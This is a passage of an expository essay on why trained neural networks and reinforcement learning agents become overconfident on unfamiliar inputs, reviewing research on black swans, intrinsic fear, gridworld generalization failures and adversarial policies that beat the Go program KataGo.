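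3. The softmax function turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by dividing exp(f_k) by the sum of all the exponentials. As the gap grows, the probability of the leading class approaches 100%.

With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, for example, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

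The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel brightness is limited. Within the normal range of brightness, the results were less extreme, though still poor. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers and about 83% on noise, whereas an even split among ten classes would give 10%. The digit network's confidence fell from 99% on digits to 46% on noise. Some networks don't behave as the theorem describes. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, approach an even split far from the data.

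Estimates of quantities can go wrong in a similar way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once it leaves the training range. This causes errors when the true relationship isn't linear. Suppose the delivery robot needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and its training never went above 2 metres per second. If the network has learned the curve well up to that speed and then continues in a straight line, it predicts a stopping distance of 5 metres at 6 metres per second, when the robot actually needs 9.

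Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that networks of GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, also diverge outside the training range. They report that even ensembles of several networks were confidently wrong on inputs far outside that range.

Layer normalization rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that an infinitely wide network without it can produce arbitrarily large outputs for some training sets, while a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded. Their experiments on small networks were consistent with this result. However, a bounded output can still be inaccurate, and the bound may still allow high confidence. For example, a two-class classifier whose top score can lead by at most 5 can reach 99.3%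 confidence.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) directly challenges the idea that networks are overconfident on strange inputs. The researchers tested networks on eight image and text datasets, using inputs that differed from the training data in various ways. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this answer is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data, so its confidence falls. The researchers traced the effect to weaker internal signals. Unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned weights poorly, so constants built into the network come to dominate the output. Inputs designed to fool the network were an exception.

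The two findings are compatible, because Hein's theorem is about scaling an input without limit, while Kang's experiments used inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. But the constant answer isn't necessarily cautious. Kang and colleagues tested networks on a CIFAR-10 task that gave a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As the images got noisier, one network's predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A network trained in the usual way to predict the correct label almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct answer in training.

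The same logic suggests that a policy trained only where continuing was the right choice will tend to continue when conditions become strange. This is only an inference from the experiments by Kang and colleagues, who left multi-step reinforcement learning to future work. Predicting rewards would not help the agent in the two-action example, because the average reward in its clean record is 11 for the risky action and 10 for the safe one.

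### Many worlds fit the same training episodes

Training episodes are usually consistent with more than one environment. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosures' windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right enclosure. With enough practice the robot reads every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map one time in five, so peeking would work better. The otters' location is effectively hidden from a robot that can't reliably read new maps, even though the map contains the answer and the task is therefore fully observable in the usual sense.

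Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. It is a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment. Write D for the training data and P(M | D) for the probability of each candidate environment M given those data. Each episode draws one M at random, and the agent has to act without knowing which. A good policy π makes the average

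E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

as large as possible, where J_M(π) is its expected return in environment M. If the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are correct, this average equals the expected return on deployment.

A policy can be the best one in nearly every candidate environment and still do badly on this measure. In one of the paper's proofs, an agent can "stay" for a reward of 0 or "switch". Switching earns 1 in the likely world but loses c in an unlikely world, which has probability ε, so always switching earns an average of 1 − (c + 1)ε per step. With ε = 1% and c = 199, always switching has a 99% chance of being optimal but loses an average of 1 point per step. Choosing at random loses half a point, and staying loses nothing. This is similar to the two-action example, but the uncertainty here is epistemic because the disaster happens either every time the agent switches or never,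 rather than with some chance on each try.

A second proof uses two equally likely worlds and three actions:

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying is the best action for an agent that doesn't know which world it is in and can't remember earlier rewards, even though each world has a better action. Training an agent separately in each world would never teach it to stay, and combining the two resulting policies wouldn't either. This may explain why caution is hard to learn through ordinary reinforcement learning. In any environment the agent fully understands, some bolder action usually earns more reward.

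An experiment in the same paper shows a milder version of the failure. The agent looked at a picture of a piece of clothing and guessed its label, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it was right or had guessed 20 times. A DQN trained on 10,000 pictures learned to name the right label on its first guess. On new pictures it was sometimes wrong, and then it repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of guesses. An agent that ruled out each failed guess did equally well in training and much better on new pictures. The DQN had never needed a second guess in training, so training had not rewarded it for having one. Making a policy more random everywhere isn't a general solution, because the agent needs to vary its actions where it is ignorant and act decisively elsewhere.

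The paper's method, LEEP, uses an ensemble of four policies. Each trains on a different random sample of the training levels and is penalised for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, with 200 levels for training. On new levels, LEEP clearly outscored PPO, a standard training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

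LEEP's gains came on levels from the same generator as the training levels. It builds its candidate worlds by resampling the training levels, so if no training level contains ice, no candidate world will either. The LEEP paper describes this as a crude approximation to the full problem.

### Where the turkey comparison breaks down

Unlike the turkey, an agent influences the record it learns from, and this corrects some of its errors. If the robot overrates a route, it takes that route more often, and the disappointing returns lower its estimate. Training by trial and error therefore tends to remove overestimates that everyday experience can contradict, including many created by the optimizer's curse, but leaves those it almost never contradicts, like the 11 for the risky action. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past decisions, so it can't correct its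 estimates this way during training and is closer to the turkey.

Designers can also help by making the simulator produce disasters more often. In the two-action example, they could program the disaster to happen once in 100 tries instead of once in 100,000, so that 10,000 tries would include about 100 disasters. If the learning algorithm counts each disaster at a thousandth of its weight, and each ordinary return at very slightly more than its full weight, the estimate for the risky action would be about 1, with a standard error of about 1. The agent would then choose the safe action after the same number of tries that misled nine agents in ten. But the designers would have to know roughly how often the disaster really happens, and people often misjudge rare risks.

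## Can a black swan arise in a world that does not change?

A black swan can arise in a world that does not change. In the two-action example, the chance of disaster is the same on every try, yet nine agents in ten learn to prefer the risky action. With enough tries, though, those agents would discover the danger. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a source of black swans that more experience might not remove. It argues that people can misjudge how likely an event is, and how bad it would be, even when neither changes. Engineers who make this mistake can pass it on to a policy by setting a penalty too low or leaving a danger out of the simulator.

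Lee and colleagues write that most algorithms for coping with black swans assume that the environment varies over time. Their main counterexample is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours in 2008. A government measure of its capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7% throughout, so in their view only investors' perception had changed. This example is weaker than it looks, because a bank survives only while others will lend to it, so its situation does change when lenders lose confidence.

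Their story of Victor Prather is more convincing. In 1961 he rode a balloon to 113,720 feet to test a space suit, and the test succeeded. After coming down in the ocean he opened his faceplate for fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when the suit filled. An open suit had always been dangerous in water, but the planners had considered the faceplate a minor detail.

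Whether a world counts as changing also depends on how one describes it. Lee and colleagues show that any black swan arises in a fixed world over a short enough period. A world can also count as fixed over a long period, since the turkey's slaughter is part of a yearly cycle that never varies. It is often more useful to ask whether further observation would correct the mistake.

### Three models of one world

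Lee and colleagues use Markov decision processes (MDPs) to describe the real world and two human versions of it. The ground MDP, M, is the world as it is. The human MDP, M†, has the same states and actions, but distorted rewards and chances of reaching each situation. The human-estimation MDP, M̂†, is what someone works out from data already distorted in this way.

Suppose robots that slide into the canal stop transmitting, and the delivery company's logging program deletes every trip on which a robot stops transmitting. The engineers also believe that a robot loses 100 points for a fall, when it really loses 1,000. The long way round is still worth 8 points.

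| Model | Chance of a fall from the bridge | Average return from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Real world, M | 0.5% | 4.95 |
| Perceived world, M† | 0% | 10 |
| Estimate from the logs, M̂† | 0% | 10, however many trips |

After a million crossings, about 5,000 robots are in the canal and the logs still put the bridge at 10.

This case meets Lee and colleagues' definition of a black swan in a fixed world. They define it as a state and action whose perceived reward exceeds its true reward by more than some large amount C, and whose perceived probability is zero although its true probability is small but above zero.

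### How people distort values and probabilities

The distortions come from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. Expected value multiplies each outcome x by its probability p and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, replaces this with

Σ w(p) u(x).

The function u describes how outcomes feel. Small losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The function w distorts probabilities but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The cumulative version applies w to running totals of probability instead of single probabilities, so the distorted weights still add up to 1.

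The hypothesis requires people to underweight rare losses, and Lee and colleagues define w for losses accordingly. But prospect theory is better known for finding that people overweight rare losses, and the 2025 version of *A Black Swan Hypothesis* describes people as tending to overestimate rare events. The paper's insurance example shows the conflict. Someone can pay a premium of 15 or run a 1% risk of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so declining the insurance is cheaper on average, but Lee and colleagues expect most people to buy it.

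Their functions predict that people will decline the insurance. If each further unit of loss matters less, losing 1,000 feels at most 67 times as bad as losing 15. If people also treat a 1% chance of loss as less than 1%, taking the gamble feels less than two-thirds as bad as paying the premium.

People probably underestimate some dangers and overestimate others, depending on how they learn about them. Lee and colleagues cite research on workers in dangerous jobs who underestimate the risk because they have never seen an accident, and on news coverage that leads people to overestimate the risk of plane crashes. The workers are in much the same position as the turkey.

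### When does a distortion change the best choice?

A distorted view of the world does no harm if it leads to the same decisions. Lee and colleagues compare the best policy in the real world with the best policy in the distorted one, and state three results:

- With one step (T = 1), the two policies are the same.
- With two states (|S| = 2), they are the same for any number of steps.
- With three states and two steps, there are transition probabilities and rewards for which they differ, even if people perceive every reward correctly.

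The one-step result depends on each action having a fixed reward. If the bridge has a reward of 4.95 and the long way a reward of 8, any increasing u keeps the long way ahead. But the 4.95 is already a correct average of falls and safe crossings, taken before any distortion. If a single step can end in either a delivery or a fall, a robot that perceives the 0.5% chance of falling as 0.05% values the bridge at about 9.5 and crosses it. This is why the insurance example needs two steps in their model, one in which the person chooses and another in which they discover the outcome.

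The proof for two states assumes that no rewards arrive before the last step. Without that assumption, misperceiving a probability can change the choice even when there are only two states. For example, a machine is either working or broken. Servicing it costs 5 and guarantees that it will work tomorrow, while skipping the service leaves a 1% risk of a breakdown that costs 1,000. Skipping therefore costs 10 on average, so servicing is better. An owner who perceives the 1% as 0.1% estimates the average cost of skipping at 1 and skips the service.

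The two-state theorem holds if rewards depend only on the state, but fails as stated if they also depend on the action. When rewards depend only on the state, the best action is always the one most likely to lead to the better state. Distorting the probabilities with w does not change which action that is, because a larger probability stays larger after distortion.

The three-state result needs only one example, such as the footbridge. A trip can end in a fast delivery, a slow delivery or the canal, and a robot that perceives a 0.5% chance as 0.05% loses about 3 points a trip. Lee and colleagues prove that harm is impossible in some very small problems and possible in a slightly larger one. They also conclude that the harm grows as environments become more complex and horizons longer, which may be true, but their theorems don't establish it.

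### A gap that more data do not close

The main theorem compares the values of a policy π in the three models. As the agent collects more data, the estimated value converges to the perceived value. The perceived value can still differ from the real one, by at least a constant times

[(R_max − R_bs) ε_min − R_bs ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max².

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, and R_bs is the size of loss beyond which people's perception is off by more than C. The smallest probability of a black swan is ε_min, and the upper limit on that probability is ε_bs. The expression does not include the number of observations.

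The idea is sound, as the robots in the canal show, but the bound is weaker than it looks. Since ε_min cannot exceed ε_bs, the expression is positive only if R_bs is less than half of R_max. If the worst loss is 1,000 and people misjudge only losses above 600, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Yet we would expect people to misjudge only the most extreme losses when black swans are involved.

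The theorem also concerns the value of a policy rather than the quality of its decisions, so it can apply to a robot that overrates every route equally and still picks the right one. The theorem also assumes that the distortion never changes, whereas in practice the loss of 5,000 robots would prompt someone to investigate, which could lead to a correction.

Lee and colleagues want people to correct their perceptions, and their last theorem concerns how often they should do so. It estimates how long an agent will take to meet its first black swan. If each step independently carries a 0.5% chance of a black swan, the agent has a 95% chance of meeting one within 598 steps, close to the 600 that the rule of three gives.

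The published formula is different:

t ≥ log(δ/p_min) / log(1 − p_max) + 1,

where δ is the desired chance, and p_min and p_max are bounds on p. For the same numbers it gives about −1,046 steps. The proof calculates the chance that the first black swan arrives exactly at step t, when the theorem needs the chance that it arrives by step t. It also fails to reverse an inequality when dividing by a negative logarithm.

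The practical advice to correct more often when black swans are more frequent doesn't depend on the formula. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a single step, which rules out permanent disasters such as the slaughter of a turkey. If a disaster is permanent, the correction has to come before it happens.

### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how AI safety research should treat rare events, go further and conclude that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They write π\* for the best policy in the real world and π† for the policy that looks best in the perceived one. The robustness gap is

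Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†),

with both values measured in the real world. They define a black swan as a large gap, which leaves out rarity. A robot that wasted an hour on every trip through bad planning could have a large gap without anything unusual ever happening.

Jin and Lee's central theorem adapts the three-state result. They claim that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some distorted perception makes π† catastrophically bad. From this they infer that realistic AI systems will always miss some rare dangers, but that doesn't follow. One could draw a map of any riverside town that sends drivers into the water, but that doesn't mean every map of the town does so. To prove inevitability, they would have to show that every perception people might plausibly hold leads to a large gap. The theorem also needs an extra condition, since no distortion can do harm in an environment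 where all actions earn the same reward.

They add a lower bound on the gap:

Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε).

In this formula, c is the error in the perceived value of π†, δ is how much better π† looks than π\*, and ε is the error in the perceived value of π\*. For the footbridge with the faulty logs, c is 5.05, δ is 2 and ε is 0. The bound is therefore 3.05, which is exactly what the robot loses per trip. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a large c. Jin and Lee justify that assumption by citing the theorem about constructed distortions, so the bound adds no new reason to expect a large c.

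The history of attacks on machine learning gives them better support. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that altered physical objects could, then that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger during training. According to Jin and Lee, people thought each attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. Users also keep finding new "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a language model's safeguards. This record is a good reason to expect more surprises wherever attackers are looking for them, but it is weaker evidence that the weather will surprise a robot.

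Jin and Lee also point out that researchers disagree about extreme risks from AI, so at least one camp must be wrong. But the people building the system may not be in that camp.

### Getting better through shocks

Jin and Lee propose making AI systems "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve under stress, whereas robust things only withstand it. They recommend controlled exposure to rare events in simulators and small trial deployments, followed by monitoring after release. Developers would use each surprise to revise their picture of the world and share what they learned, perhaps through a public list of known failures like the one for software vulnerabilities.

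The formal definition of antifragility uses the robustness gap, which developers measure at each revision and average over all revisions so far. The system is antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises. By this test, any system that learns is antifragile, whether or not shocks contributed to the improvement.

The best policy for the real world is usually unknown, so Jin and Lee also let developers measure the gap against the best model they can build. By this measure, a turkey that steadily improved at finding grain would count as antifragile for a thousand days, because the best model it could build would not include the butcher.

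The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogies to vaccines, muscles that grow with exercise, and bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Jin and Lee also cite projects in which people write questions to make a language system fail and developers use them to improve it, though they say such examples often show only part of what they mean by antifragility. They report no experiments of their own. They call the design of antifragile methods an open problem and accept that no method can guarantee steady improvement in a sufficiently hostile or erratic environment.

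The analogies suggest limits. A vaccine works because it resembles the disease, so a stress test may help mainly with disasters that resemble the test. A population of bacteria becomes resistant because the antibiotic kills the susceptible ones, so it is a poor model for a company with one fleet of robots.

### What the standard model leaves out

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) focus on events that nobody has thought of. They argue that the mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out Knightian uncertainty. To illustrate, they quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

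Researchers have relaxed the requirements of an MDP in many ways, for example by allowing hidden states or a range of possible probabilities. Lehman and colleagues object that nearly every version still requires somebody to describe in advance how the world might vary. In meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, whoever chooses the range of tasks has to do this.

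They also identify several more specific gaps:

- **Distant consequences.** Most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points that lies 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.04 points today.
- **Separate episodes.** A robot may gain a little speed on each trip by wearing out its motors, because the training objective ignores the next trip.
- **Many copies.** Training evaluates one policy, but a company may install it in hundreds of cars, which can then all fail in the same strange weather on the same day.

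Their most serious criticism is that optimizing against known risks can increase unknown ones. An airliner that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination saves money on every normal flight, but has no reserve if something unforeseen happens.

Lehman and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues as theoretical evidence that standard methods for managing risk can't cope with black swans even in a fixed world. Lee and colleagues do argue this, but in a review of other people's research, and none of their theorems is about such a method.

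Mathematics can also include Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two options whose chances of paying out come from an unknown and possibly hostile process. The agent is given only a constraint on those chances, and it picks the option with the best worst case. It does not switch even if the other option repeatedly pays better, because the process might be making that option look attractive only to pay less once the agent chooses it. A turkey that reasoned this way would not have taken a thousand meals as evidence that it was safe. The objection still applies in a weaker form, because someone has to supply the constraint.

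### Has evolution solved the problem?

Lehman and colleagues offer biological evolution as proof that a system can handle unfamiliar conditions better than learned policies do. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships, and they thrived there although they had not evolved in those waters. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues thought a self-driving system trained only in the United States was very unlikely to cope with British roads without further training.

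They explain evolution's success with four mechanisms. Lineages that cannot survive die out, and this test has no time limit. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each a different bet on the future. Each species' adaptations create new problems for the others. And evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns. Evolution's strategy is diversify-and-filter, whereas machine learning mostly relies on what they call anticipate-and-train, in which engineers imagine what might happen and train one policy on it.

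The comparison is biased in evolution's favor because it includes the mussels that spread through the Great Lakes but not the species that arrived and died. A long record of survival doesn't prove robustness either. Lehman and colleagues mention that trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before they went extinct. Still, a lineage's record is much better evidence than the turkey's, because the lineage has survived many changes of climate and predators, while the turkey has lived on only one farm.

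The larger difficulty is that evolution filters by killing, which makes the surviving population robust but not the individual. Engineers could copy the method in simulation by training many different policies and discarding those that fail on unusual tests, as Lehman and colleagues suggest. But they would have to think of those tests, so they would still need some of the anticipation they were trying to avoid.

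### Can broad training supply what the mathematics lacks?

A policy can be more robust than the formalism behind it. Unlike the turkey, a language model trained on much of the internet was trained on text about butchers, Thanksgiving and Knightian uncertainty. Such models can also adapt in context, adjusting to new information in the prompt without further training. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge both points, and accept that very broad data and large networks' ability to generalize cover much of what the open world demands. They doubt that these cover everything, and think that reasoning can leave out unknown dangers as easily as it can address them.

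One of Lehman and colleagues' main examples, ARC, was already becoming less convincing when they published in January 2025. ARC is a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to require skills with little support in a model's training data. Language models had struggled with it for years, but at the end of 2024 Chollet announced a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3. Lehman and colleagues themselves call such failures "a moving target", and many of the others they list come from models of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

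Success on ARC is good evidence that a model can pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It is weaker evidence about black swans, because each puzzle comes with examples of the new rule and a wrong answer does no damage. Failed attempts also do little harm in the text game with the broken lock. If the first sign of change is the disaster itself, the agent can't adapt in context soon enough and has to rely on what it had already learned.

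## Have trained agents failed in this way?

Trained agents have repeated disasters that they had experienced before and forgotten, and have run into dangers that were missing from their training. Those missing dangers are the closest match to the turkey's butcher. Researchers have also trained opponents to search for an agent's weaknesses, and these opponents have beaten Go programs that are normally far stronger than any human. The Go programs give the clearest evidence of overconfidence because they estimate their own chance of winning. Failures by self-driving cars matter more but are harder to interpret.

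### Disasters that agents forgot

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show how a DQN can forget a catastrophe. The player stands at a position s between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus a random amount of about the same size. The reward is s, so it increases as the player climbs, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and dies.

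A player who always walks right from the middle of the hill falls off after about 50 turns, with a return of about 38. A player who climbs to 0.9 and hovers there collects about 0.9 points a turn indefinitely. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but as training continued, it drifted into always moving right and still fell off from time to time. Moving right is the better choice almost everywhere on the hill, and once falls became rare, the training data contained little evidence that it was the wrong choice near the top. Lipton and colleagues describe the same problem in a hypothetical robot barber, which receives more reward for a closer shave until the blade gets too close.

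They found something similar in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

Unlike the turkey, these agents had met the disaster many times before and forgotten it.

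The remedy that Lipton and colleagues proposed, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F(s), which estimates the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. Whenever the agent dies, the training program adds the last k states to a permanent list of dangerous ones. Earlier states from the same episode go on a list of safe ones. F trains on equal numbers from each list, so dangerous states always make up half of its examples, however rare deaths become. The Q-learning target then becomes

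r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

With k = 5 and λ = 40, every fearful agent stopped dying within 14 runs of Adventure Seeker. In Cart-Pole, k = 5 was less reliable. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed often because F predicted danger only five moves ahead, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used k = 20, and the fearful agents far outperformed ordinary DQNs. Showing a DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help.

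The fear penalty might make an agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it can lose as a result. They assumed that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, meaning within k steps of a catastrophe. If F is accurate, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε points per step compared with the best policy without it. With λ = 40, the limit is 0.04 points per step when ε = 0.1%, but when ε = 2.5% it is 1 point, which guarantees nothing because that is the full range of the reward.

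The same algebra shows that the fearful policy spends no more time in danger than the original best policy. However, the theorem compares ideal policies, whereas forgetting happens when training fails to keep a good one. The evidence that fear prevents forgetting therefore comes from the experiments.

A second theorem allows for errors in F, which shrink as examples accumulate. But even for a very simple fear model, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the proof's upper bound on the error rate stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until the model has about 41,600 examples.

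The results on Atari games were mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, fearful agents scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest they scored higher but died about as often, perhaps because they were trading lives for points. The largest improvement came in Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. The ordinary DQN never scored in its few thousand episodes. That result shows that fear can speed up learning, but it is little evidence about forgetting, since the ordinary agent had never learned to cross.

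Intrinsic fear also requires someone to label the catastrophes, and the agent has to experience some before F can learn anything. This is acceptable in a simulator, but it is no use to an agent that can't survive its first catastrophe.

### Teaching fear by example

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear without making it die first, much as a parent warns a child about a hot stove. The agent had to find a goal along a simulated pavement while seeing only part of its surroundings. A wrong move could end the episode, but there was no penalty for this, so the agent got no direct signal that the move was dangerous.

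The researchers recorded 38 short image sequences showing an approach to the danger and 38 that did not. They trained a network with a memory to tell the two apart, then penalised the agent whenever its recent views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average reward from the game |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 steps | 0 |
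| Fear at a low threshold (0.25) | 129 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear at a middle threshold (0.60) | 135 steps | 0.000 |
| Fear at a high threshold (0.95) | 108 steps | 0.001 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 steps | 0.000 |

Fear at the low and middle thresholds kept agents alive somewhat longer, but they almost never reached the goal. A method that started from a known optimal policy earned 0.769. Fear based on single images backfired because it penalised the agent almost constantly, so the agent could reduce its losses by ending the episode sooner.

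The experiment shows that an agent can partly learn to avoid a danger from a few dozen examples of it. But the researchers had to know about the danger to record the examples, so the method does not help with black swans that nobody has anticipated.

### A bridge that moved by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear, small example of an unseen danger. The researchers trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The agents gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step, with a limit of 100 steps. After a million steps of training on a single map, the researchers moved the bridge up or down by one cell.

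An agent that crossed quickly would still have scored well above zero. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged −72.5, and A2C, which trains a policy directly, averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

The agents could see the whole map, including the new position of the lava. But the same moves had always worked in training, so the agents had never been rewarded for checking where the lava was. Running into the lava fits the prediction that a policy trained to continue will continue when it should stop. Bumping into a wall fits less well, because the agent's behaviour became erratic. These scores don't show whether the agents still expected a high return, so the experiment shows overconfidence only in the sense of acting without caution.

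Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training map. They noted that training on many different lava maps would have made the test map familiar to the agents, so the test would have required little generalization.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested how much variety in training matters using CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through automatically generated levels to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they were pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

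The stakes in this experiment were low, but it shows why the amount of training data can be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in new situations. The coin was in the same place in thousands of training levels, so the agent could not learn from them whether it was supposed to reach the coin or the end of the level. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere could teach it the difference. The designers could fix the problem with so few levels because they knew what to vary.

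### Go programs that were sure of winning

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and it can easily beat the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its moves. It began with a random network and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo but had not become a strong Go player, since human amateurs could still beat it.

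The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo improves its moves by searching possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72% of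 50 games.

KataGo's network estimates its probability of winning. In the games it lost, that estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the ring was captured. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo could remain confident many moves after its position had become hopeless. Its estimate was wrong, so this is overconfidence in a stronger sense than the lava world can show.

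As with the turkey, KataGo's record before the attack looked excellent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Rings of this kind are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it learned little about them even from a very large number of games against itself.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that should make a strong player almost certain to win.

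### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which an attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate soon fell sharply, and the adversary lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

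Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. In one, an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo learned to respond, over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence.

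| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (different adversary) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All five adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Humans barely notice the differences between the versions and find them all about equally easy to stop. Another adversary exploited a new weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched further.

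The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits against the network from the nine-round defence won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took little compute, and in the nine-round experiment each repaired network soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. But KataGo learned to stop one version of the ring attack without learning that rings in general can be captured.

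Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to explore it. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the resulting analysis as significantly stronger. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues is a reason not to assume that these networks are also safe from ring attacks. Their transformer was weaker than KataGo's usual networks but reached the level of top human players, and the original adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

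### Why a searched-for weakness is not a natural accident

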